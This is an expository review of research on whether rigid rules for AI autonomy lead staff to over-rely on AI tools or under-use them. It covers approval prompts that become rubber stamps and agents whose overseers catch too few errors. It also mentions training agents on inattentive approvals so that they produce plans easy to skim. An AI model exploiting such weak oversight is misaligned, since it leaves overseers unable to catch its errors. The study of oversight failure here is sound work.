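# Do rigid rules on AI autonomy lead organisations to over-rely on AI tools or to under-use them?

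## What autonomy rules are, and how over-reliance and under-use are measured

An autonomy rule is an organisation's rule on what an AI tool may do alone, who must approve or may overrule its output, and when staff must or must not use it. A hospital might let a program flag suspicious X-rays but require a radiologist to sign every report. A benefits office might let a program reject claims with no official involved. A software company might use an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, and require an engineer to approve each command before it runs. A rule is rigid if it applies in the same way to all cases and the people doing the work cannot adjust it.

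A rigid rule could do harm in two opposite ways. Staff might follow the tool when it is wrong, or they might ignore it when it is right, in which case their employer may drop it. Both failures occurred long before today's AI models. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people rely on machines, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

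The same rule might lead to over-reliance or under-use. If clerks must approve every output of a tool, one who has three hundred approvals a day may stop reading them, while another who finds that checking an output takes as long as doing the work by hand may stop using the tool. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) surveyed pilots at a US airline and concluded that good written guidance and procedures reduce automation complacency, in which operators stop supervising and monitoring the automation as their job requires. The survey is based on answers from 4.5 percent of the airline's pilots and concerns flight decks, so it is weak evidence about AI tools in offices, but it gives a reason to doubt that firm rules always make people less attentive.

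### Autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a step on a scale from full human control to action with no human involved. Engineers have graded machines this way since the 1970s, and the usual starting point is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operator of such an arm might move it directly, or have the computer run a stored routine for taking a nut off a bolt and step in only if something jammed.

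A single number, or a label such as "semi-autonomous", doesn't show which parts of a task a system may do without a human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A hospital might let software collect blood results and compute a risk score on its own, let it only suggest a dose, and leave the injection entirely to a nurse.

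*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents and defines each level by the role left to the user. It keeps the model, software tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and changes only that role. An operator plans and runs the research, while the agent suggests search terms or completes code and executes nothing without approval. A collaborator edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan, pauses it and asks for changes, but may have no way to take control or edit the output directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer reads the activity log and has only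 an emergency off-switch as a control.

The approver's role matters most for the question of rigid rules because it keeps a person in the process while requiring very little of them. An approver can keep approving without paying attention, whereas an operator who stops paying attention gets no work done, and somebody notices. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this level, since users who disengage take less care and may approve things they did not intend. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. When people grant nearly all such requests unread, the prompt becomes a nominal check, a human approval step that formally exists but seldom changes an outcome.

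Autonomy levels describe a rule but do not predict how people will behave under it, and some researchers doubt that models built on them can. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. If an office puts its staff in the approver's role, we know what they may do, but we have to observe them to find out whether they over-rely on the tool.

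### Four ways a rule can be rigid

The simplest kind of rigid rule sets one level of autonomy for all cases. A bank might require two signatures on every loan that an AI tool recommends, whether the loan is for £500 or £500,000, and whether the reviewer joined last week or twenty years ago. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers in its design standard for automation to match procedures to the user's expertise with the system, which a single level for novices and veterans can hardly do.

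A rule can also forbid staff to override the tool, meaning to decide to depart from its recommendation. The caseworker must then enter the score even if they think it is absurd. Staff have no discretion in this case, because the rule leaves them no room to override.

Perhaps more often, the rule lets staff override the tool but makes overriding harder than accepting. For example, staff may be able to accept a recommendation with one click but need a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it. This gives a tired employee a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the case. An auditor who reads only the policy document will miss this, because the document gives staff full discretion.

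The remaining form is the blanket usage mandate or ban. A usage mandate requires staff to use AI tools or sets a target for how much they use them. It governs whether people open the tool but not what they do with its answers, so an engineer can meet a weekly target and discard every reply. A ban guarantees under-use whenever the tool would have been right and useful, even if staff judge the tool well.

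An organisation can combine these, for example by requiring staff to use a tool and making its recommendations hard to reject. Anyone who studies the result then has to work out which of the two constraints caused the harm.

### Over-reliance, under-use and abandonment

The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers impose without due regard for its effect on human performance. With AI tools, over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Under-use means rejecting the output, or not consulting the tool, when the output would have been right and useful.

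The older definitions assume that people can choose whether to use automation. Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as voluntary, and *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both over-reliance and under-use to bad choices by people who have the option of working by hand. Rigid rules may remove that option. If a caseworker must enter the tool's score and the score is wrong, the office has acted on an error even though the caseworker misjudged nothing. It therefore makes sense to measure over-reliance by what the office did with the output, and to ask separately whether the employee or the rule's author made the choice.

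Reliance also comes in degrees. A doctor may move an estimate halfway towards the tool's figure, neither accepting nor rejecting it. Lee and See treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging the automation, and admit that this simplifies a more graded process. Most available counts are simplified in the same way.

Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop using a tool. It differs from staff ignoring a tool, which the organisation may keep paying for and listing in its annual report for years. Once the organisation abandons the tool, it disappears from those records, even if some staff used it well. A manager may cancel a contract after seeing that staff ignore the tool, but a budget cut or a lawsuit can also end the use of a tool that everybody consulted.

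If staff do better without a tool, abandoning it corrects the mistake of adopting it. Individual employees who ignore a tool may also be right to do so. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and explain that people who set an alarm's sensitivity often overlook how rare the condition is. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a certain infection, and an alarm catches every case but also goes off for 2 percent of healthy patients. Among a thousand patients, it gives one true alarm and about twenty false ones. A nurse who ignores all of them has under-used the tool once, for the infected patient. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how harmful a missed infection is and how long each check takes, neither of which can be learned from a count of ignored alarms.

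### Why an acceptance rate proves neither failure

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that staff accept, is the figure most readily available to organisations, but it cannot establish over-reliance or under-use by itself. For example, two offices could each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and both have an acceptance rate of 90%. Office A accepts all 900 right recommendations and no wrong ones, while Office B accepts 810 right ones and 90 wrong ones.

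| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 900 | 810 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong ones accepted) | 0% | 90% |
| Under-use (share of right ones rejected) | 0% | 10% |

Both offices accept 90 percent of the tool's recommendations. Office A has judged every case correctly, while Office B has followed 90 percent of the tool's errors and rejected 10 percent of its right answers. Office B's staff accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so their review is no better on average than rejecting every tenth recommendation unread. If each case is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, Office B ends with 820 correct decisions, compared with the 900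 it would have had by accepting every recommendation.

A little algebra shows how far the ambiguity reaches. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the share of right ones that staff reject, and *o* the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*.

When *p* and the acceptance rate are both 0.9, the equation reduces to *o* = 9*u*. Over-reliance could then rise from zero to 100 percent as under-use rose from zero to about 11 percent, without changing the acceptance rate.

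Extreme acceptance rates are more informative if someone knows the tool's accuracy. Staff who accept 990 of the 1,000 recommendations must have accepted at least 90 of the 100 wrong ones, and staff who accept 500 must have rejected at least 400 right ones. Neither inference is possible without the accuracy figure, because a 99 percent acceptance rate would be appropriate for a tool that is right 99 percent of the time.

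Organisations often cannot check whether a tool's advice was right. For example, a bank that refuses a loan on a tool's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Zero over-reliance is also not always a sensible target, because staff who cannot tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones may do best to accept them all, as the comparison with Office B showed. Accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one are also seldom equally harmful.

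Laboratory researchers avoid the problem of unknown accuracy by setting the right answers in advance. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) showed students about 200 slides of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. After each slide, students saw the answer of a computer routine described as a contrast detector, then gave their own. The detector was accurate on 60, 75 or 90 percent of slides, depending on the group. The researchers measured misuse, or over-reliance, as the probability that a student erred when the detector was wrong, and disuse, or under-use, as the probability that a student erred when the detector was right. The probability was 0.27 for misuse and 0.13 for disuse, and misuse was the larger problem at all three levels of accuracy.

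These are the two rates needed in the office example, but part of the 0.27 may not be due to the detector. A student who only glimpsed a well-hidden soldier might have missed him without it too. Isolating the detector's influence also requires the error rate of people working unaided on the same slides.

In related experiments, the same researchers withheld the detector's verdict until each student had recorded an answer. Afterwards, the students could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly drawn slides, and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had learned that the detector had far outperformed them, 81 percent chose their own answers. These students under-used the detector rather than over-relying on it. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since people who see the verdict first can rely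 on it instead of searching for themselves. The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because one set of experiments counted errors on each slide and the other recorded a single choice at the end. Still, an organisation can set a rule on whether staff see the tool's answer before or after forming their own, and that small change may be enough to turn over-reliance into under-use, or the reverse.

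### Recognising technical framing

Rigid rules may come from technical framing, which means deciding how much to automate from the tool's performance and cost alone, without examining the work, incentives and accountability around it. Parasuraman and Riley observed in 1997 that most writing on automation focused on technical issues, which they found unsurprising given how ingenious the systems were.

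Specialists' models give less weight to performance figures. Parasuraman and colleagues make the consequences for human performance the primary test of how far to automate, and the machine's reliability one of the secondary tests. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of a monitoring task, in which the alarm setting that worked best for the machine alone did not work best for the machine and its operator together. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. An accuracy figure therefore doesn't determine the level of autonomy, which somebody has to choose on other grounds or by default.

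Whether a decision about autonomy reflects technical framing depends on who made it, on what grounds, and whether anyone studied the users' work beforehand. In a hypothetical claims department, the head of IT reads a vendor's report of 95 percent accuracy, compares the licence fee with the wage bill, and sets the tool to decide alone, without anyone studying the assessors' work. In another, a claims manager watches assessors for a month, learns which files they disagree about and who is accountable for a wrong refusal, and then lets the same tool decide alone on routine files. Both departments give the tool the same autonomy over routine claims, but only the first does so through technical framing.

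Written records can understate or overstate how closely an organisation studied its users' work before buying a tool. Procurement papers preserve accuracy figures and prices, but a manager may spend a month observing the work without leaving a document, so the lack of a published study is weak evidence that nobody looked. A formal consultation may have taken place only after the contract was signed. Even where technical framing came before a failure, it may not have caused it, because the tool may have been bad and a careful study of the users' work might have led to the same rule.

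## Why fixed rules might cause either failure, and the case for them

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) argue in *Humans and Automation* that over-reliance and under-use can both begin before a machine is in use. Both can result from abuse, their term for imposing automation without due regard for human performance. The operators get whatever work the machine doesn't do, so their role is a by-product of the automation. They may then rely on the machine too much or stop using it.

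Suppose an insurer buys a program that settles claims and tells its assessors to approve each settlement. If the program is nearly always right and the screen shows only the sum to be paid, assessors have little reason to look closely and little information to check, so occasional errors get through. If most of the program's warnings are false alarms, assessors learn to ignore them. In both cases, the insurer chose the program's settings without considering what approving settlements would be like.

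Parasuraman and Riley claim only that abuse can promote the two failures, and they add that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation. A theory that allows either failure could fit any result unless it also specifies which conditions lead to which failure. The theory also concerns neglect rather than rigidity, so it implies that staff are at greater risk with full discretion over a tool nobody has examined than under a rigid rule whose author studied their work.

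### Dividing work between people and machines

People have compared humans with machines to decide what to automate since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed eleven such comparisons. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint and defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Humans appeared to be better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Several entries are out of date, since machines now recognise patterns and learn from examples.

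An engineer who took the list literally would automate every function that a machine performs better and leave the rest to the operator. The weakness of this approach to function allocation, as engineers call it, is that the remaining functions may not make up a sensible job. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason described the difficulty as a paradox, in which a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and the tasks that nobody can describe fall to the ill-defined flexibility of a human being. Fitts had noticed much the same problem by 1962, when he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

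De Winter and Dodou reply that the list is a scientific theory of how organisations do in fact divide work, which critics have mistaken for a design manual. They argue that it captures the main regularity, which is that organisations automate primarily for performance (precision, power, speed and cost). If most organisations automate on these grounds, technical framing will precede successes as well as failures, which makes it harder to blame that framing for the failures.

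The 1951 report also contained warnings that its later users tended to overlook. It urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also predicted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some skill in manual flying.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the controls and taking over when something fails. She wrote about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from flight decks, so her paper is evidence about people and workplaces, not about what current AI models can do.

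Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An experienced operator who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's argument, explains that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

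Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Companies have tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A rule that requires someone to click to approve an AI's work seems to have the same weakness.

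Even an operator who never tired would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" in monitoring a computer's decisions. If a decision can be fully specified, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

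Operators in this position may also resist the automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She links this to the status that comes with skill and to the misery of a job that is both very boring and very responsible. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The plant is a single anecdote, but together with the vigilance studies it suggests how the same leftover job could lead to over-reliance in one workplace and under-use in another. Operators who have lost the skill to disagree with the machine will tend to accept what it does, while those who still have that skill may prefer to do the work themselves.

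Bainbridge also discussed written procedures, which are much like rigid rules. They can't cover every possibility, so companies expect operators to fill in the gaps. She wrote that it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Her remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

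### How work changes around a machine

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that no refinement of Fitts's list would solve these problems. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Such lists assume that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods think that automation transforms the work, and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. For example, a caseworker who used to read a whole file may begin with the tool's summary instead. She will probably notice different things, and may forget where to look for what the summary leaves out. A trial that compared her accuracy with the tool's before the change is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work together afterwards.

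If this is right, it counts against fixing a rule at purchase, because the work the rule's author studied will have changed a year later. But a manager still has to choose a setting for the software, and the argument gives no guidance on which. De Winter and Dodou object that theories about people and machines complementing each other are difficult to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function.

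Sociotechnical design, which holds that organisations should design technology and working arrangements together, gives more practical guidance. It began in British coal mines. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, described how mechanisation broke up small groups of miners who had done the whole job of getting coal and decided among themselves who did what. Under the new method, each shift did one stage of the work along a long coal face and depended on the previous shift having finished its own. Trist and Bamforth reported absenteeism, a norm of low output and shifts that blamed each other. The machinery worked, but the new division of labour took away the miners' means of coping with bad conditions underground.

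Cherns (1976), in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, turned such lessons into advice. His principle of minimal critical specification is that designers should specify only what is essential. They may have to be precise about what people must achieve, but seldom about how to achieve it. He also recommended that people deal with irregularities as close as possible to where they arise. In an office, this would usually mean letting the caseworker correct a bad recommendation instead of sending it to a committee.

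This is an argument against unnecessary rules, not fixed ones. A benefits office might treat "no refusal without a named official" as essential and enforce it in every case, while letting officials choose whether to read the tool's answer before or after the file. But Cherns's principle provides no way to identify what is essential, and a compliance department and a team of caseworkers are likely to draw up quite different lists.

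### The case for fixed rules

None of these arguments establishes that people with discretion decide better than a rule, and a large body of research suggests that they often don't. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed nearly a hundred studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas, for example in diagnosing patients or predicting who would reoffend. The formulas did as well as the experts or better in virtually every study. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas a clinician's answer may vary with tiredness or with the last patient seen. Another is that clinicians seldom find out whether they were right, so they learn less from experience than they suppose.

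The usual defence of discretion is that people notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Dawes and his co-authors accepted the example but doubted that it justified a general freedom to override formulas, because experts who are allowed to make exceptions make far too many.

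These results concern average accuracy on questions with measurable outcomes, for formulas that researchers had validated on similar cases. They may not apply to an AI model that summarises a case file or an agent that edits a database. The studies also didn't test whether staff would keep using a formula they could never overrule. Consistency helps only if the tool is sound, because a bad tool with no overrides repeats the same mistake for everyone it affects. Still, given this research, anyone who assumes that more human judgement means better decisions needs to provide evidence for it.

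Fixed rules also have advantages that don't depend on accuracy. Two applicants with identical circumstances can reasonably expect identical treatment from a public office, and discretion makes their treatment depend on which official handles the case. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme that ExxonMobil staff devised for AI agents. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, partly because those conclusions determine who is accountable.

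Fixed rules also help auditors. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, where an agent always stops at a predetermined step for a person to review its work, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. Because a checkpoint applies however confident the agent is, an auditor knows where reviews should have taken place. Escalation requires less human attention but relies on the agent to recognise its own limits. If the log contains no request for help, the auditor cannot tell whether the case was easy or the agent failed to see that it was hard.

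However, fixed checkpoints do not guarantee a good review, and an office can have a perfect audit trail of checks done in name only. People also may not want uniform treatment from a machine. Safin and Balta cite Diebel and colleagues (2025), who found that people regard fully delegated AI decisions as procedurally less fair than decisions in which a human remains jointly involved.

### When discretion pays

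Whether staff should be able to overrule a tool depends on how often it is wrong, how well they can tell, and what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that staff overrule, *f* the share of right ones that they overrule, and *c* the cost of reviewing one recommendation. Compared with a rule of accepting everything unread, discretion helps if

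*e* × *d* × (loss from an error left standing) > (1 − *e*) × *f* × (loss from a wrongful override) + *c*.

The left side is what the office saves by catching errors, and the right side is what it loses by spoiling good recommendations and paying for the reviews.

In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, and staff overrule 20 percent of its wrong recommendations and 3 percent of its right ones. Although they are almost seven times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one, in 10,000 cases they catch only 100 of the 500 wrong recommendations and overrule 285 of the 9,500 right ones. Even if reviews cost nothing, discretion is therefore worth having only if an uncaught error costs more than 2.85 times as much as a wrongful override. If a wrongful override costs £100, that threshold is £285 per uncaught error, and it rises to £535 if reviewing each case costs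 £2.50 in staff time.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. The figures below are equally illustrative and leave out the cost of review.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | How many times more an uncaught error must cost than a wrongful override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 3% | 2.85 |
| More accurate tool | 1% | 20% | 3% | 14.85 |
| Staff who have lost half their ability to spot errors | 5% | 10% | 3% | 5.7 |
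| Overrides allowed only for unusual files, where the tool is weak and staff are good | 20% | 50% | 3% | 0.24 |

If a tool improves while the staff's abilities stay the same, their discretion becomes harder to justify. It also becomes harder to justify if staff lose skill, so if an office lets its staff forget how to do the work, its figures may later support removing their discretion altogether. The last row gives the best argument against a single rule for all cases. The same office could reasonably forbid overrides on routine files and encourage them on unusual ones, if it can tell them apart in advance.

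Under this formula, a mandatory approval step that nobody takes seriously is the worst arrangement, because the office pays for every review and *d* is close to zero. The office would do better to have the reviews done properly or to drop the step.

The formula assumes that overruling a wrong recommendation produces a right decision, which is true of yes-or-no questions but not of decisions such as choosing a dose. It also assumes that *d* and *f* are fixed. Both probably depend on the rule, so researchers have to measure them in organisations that changed how far staff could overrule an algorithm. The formula also leaves out equal treatment.

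### The dispute over AI agents

AI agents have revived the argument over whether to fix autonomy in advance. Zheng and colleagues give each application an allowed autonomy level, from A1, where a person calls the agent for each bounded task, to A5, where the agent acts alone within policies that people have authorised. Reviewers first assess the agent's capabilities, which set an upper limit on the level. They then choose a level with acceptable risk, based on how serious and reversible the agent's actions would be.

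Two ExxonMobil systems illustrate the method. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers judged it capable of A4, where people set the goal but don't supervise the steps. The company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but is only allowed to advise, because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

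The reasoning behind both decisions is careful and considers much more than accuracy and price. Zheng and colleagues argue that restricting the second system to advice lets a human reviewer catch a flawed recommendation. But a theory of over-reliance gives reason to doubt that tired engineers with thousands of reports to get through will catch it, and the paper reports only which levels the reviewers chose, not how people behaved afterwards.

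Under graduated autonomy, an organisation begins with frequent approvals and relaxes them as the agent proves reliable. Zheng and colleagues also allow the level of autonomy to change. A company can start an agent as an adviser, let it act once the means of reversing its actions have matured, and move it back if conditions change. But in both approaches the organisation adjusts the rule and the engineer at the screen may have no say in it, so on any given day a graduated rule can feel as rigid as a static one.

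Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can keep up the oversight that both approaches rely on. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it. Overseers practise the underlying task less, approve so many prompts that they stop reading them, and take shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, with the added problem that agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

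The argument counts especially against graduated autonomy if the agent's record consists of human approvals. If an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions and its exhausted overseer catches one in ten, the log contains only five corrections. The agent then appears to be 99.5 percent accurate when it is 95 percent accurate, and the organisation relaxes its approvals as a result. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related loop in which developers train agents on approvals from inattentive users, and so reward plans that are easy to skim. One of their remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer notices, which would also make the record more trustworthy.

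Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the evidence for lasting harm is still thin. Much of it comes from chatbots, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and research on older automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction between search engines and agents is persuasive, but the claim that people will not catch up is a forecast.

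They object to rules that place a person in the process without making that person's job possible, but they do not conclude that organisations should abandon fixed rules. Several of their proposals are fixed rules, including enforced breaks, regular practice without AI and explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. Other proposals have people record their own view before they see the agent's, or review related actions in a batch instead of approving each one.

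### What each theory predicts

If Parasuraman and Riley are right, over-reliance and under-use should both be more common where nobody studied the work beforehand, whether or not the rule was rigid. Testing this requires looking at successful projects as well as failed ones, because both may have had a technical framing.

The accounts of Bainbridge and of Mitchell and colleagues imply that over-reliance grows over time and is worst with tools that rarely fail. People who still do the work by hand should catch more errors than people who only approve it. Under-use should appear among skilled staff who resent losing the substance of their job and can avoid using the tool. If long-serving approvers were as good at catching errors as new ones, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

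Dekker and Woods's work suggests that a tool's accuracy in a trial poorly predicts how well an office will perform with it. Cherns's principle suggests that staff do better when a rule specifies the result and lets them choose the method. Both predictions are imprecise, and Jamieson and Skraaning give a reason to treat them cautiously. They agree that the outcomes of people working with automation probably depend on teamwork and trust as well as on how individuals process information. If so, the same rule could succeed in one team and fail in another.

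Dawes, Faust and Meehl imply that where outcomes are measurable and a tool has proved itself on similar cases, most overrides should make decisions worse, so an organisation that restricts them should see its results improve. A sociotechnical designer would expect the restriction to reduce motivation, encourage workarounds or eventually lead staff to abandon the tool, and these effects might not show up in the first year's accuracy figures.

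## Laboratory experiments on approval rules and user control

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same tool and the same cases and change only the rule, which few employers could do. They have mostly studied two kinds of rule. One lets people use a tool only if they accept its answers unchanged, and many choose not to use it. The other requires people to approve every step a tool takes, and most of them soon approve nearly anything.

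### Forecasts that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they saw it outperform a human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Since almost every useful algorithm makes mistakes, people who react this way will under-use almost any algorithm they become familiar with.

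In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy and could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unaltered or not at all, and 32 percent chose the model. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 percent chose it. A third group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73 percent chose it.

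In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers reduced the permitted adjustment. When people could not change the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5, and 68 percent with a limit of 2. Two percentiles is about a ninth of the model's average error, and people in that group didn't use all of it. They seem to have wanted some say in the result without needing much. Dietvorst and colleagues tested no smaller limit, so the effect may disappear below 2 percentiles.

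The amount of discretion that gets people to use a tool can therefore be far too small for them to correct its mistakes. Suppose an insurer lets its assessors change a program's payout figures by up to 1 percent. This may reduce under-use by making the assessors happier to use the program, but it does nothing about over-reliance, because they still can't stop a payout that is ten times too high.

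A third experiment, with 818 people online, began by assigning participants a way of using the model. Half had to submit its forecasts unaltered for ten students. The others could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked. People with no discretion made smaller errors than people with unlimited discretion, and did about as well as those with the 10-percentile limit. This fits Dawes, Faust and Meehl's evidence that experts make too many exceptions to formulas.

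But the people with no discretion were less satisfied. When everyone then chose a method for ten more students, only 12 percent of those who had had no discretion used the model unaltered again, compared with 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust it. More than 80 percent of people in every group still used the model in some form. Groups that could choose limited adjustment in this second round made smaller errors than groups that could choose unlimited adjustment, because their forecasts stayed closer to the model's.

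Forbidding overrides produced good forecasts when people had to use the model, and under-use appeared only when they had a choice. An employer who can compel staff to use a tool may therefore see little under-use at first. Dietvorst and colleagues think these employees may become dissatisfied or push for a change, but they measured satisfaction minutes after people had used the model and could not observe whether anyone would push for one.

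### Replications and explanations

Two other teams have repeated the basic comparison with different tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students at a German university predict share prices over ten rounds, and let some of them change a program's forecasts by up to €5. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 online participants predict hourly bicycle rentals with a model whose average error was about 80 bicycles, and let some of them change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles.

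| Experiment | Task | Chose the model when they could not change its output | Chose it when they could change it within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Test ranks | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | Test ranks | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Share prices | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

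Both teams also tested a substitute for control over the output. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group choose, once, how heavily the program should weigh market sentiment, and 58 percent used the program. With about 50 students in each group, the difference between 58 and 44 percent could easily be chance. If the result holds in workplaces, consulting staff about a tool's design may not make up for forbidding them to change its answers. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day, but this made no significant difference to how many chose the model.

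People also dislike all-or-nothing terms when the forecasts come from another person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a person's forecasts and others an algorithm's. Permission to adjust the forecasts raised the share of participants who accepted them from 21 to 41 percent for the person and from 46 to 69 percent for the algorithm.

The finding has held up well across tasks, but all these experiments used statistical models that produce a number. A caseworker can't adjust a language model's summary by two percentiles. The closest equivalent is editing the text, which may have a different effect. None of the participants was a professional forecaster at work. Dietvorst and colleagues add that a tight limit on adjustment might not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

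An organisation also can't assume that its staff will start out hostile to a tool. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Most participants in the 2015 experiments also chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. People's first beliefs about a tool tend to persist. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could delegate questions about grammar, travel and images to an AI, and those who thought it more accurate delegated more. When they saw evidence of its accuracy, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. People who start with too much or too little trust in a tool will therefore go on over-relying on it or under-using it for a while.

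### Approving one action at a time

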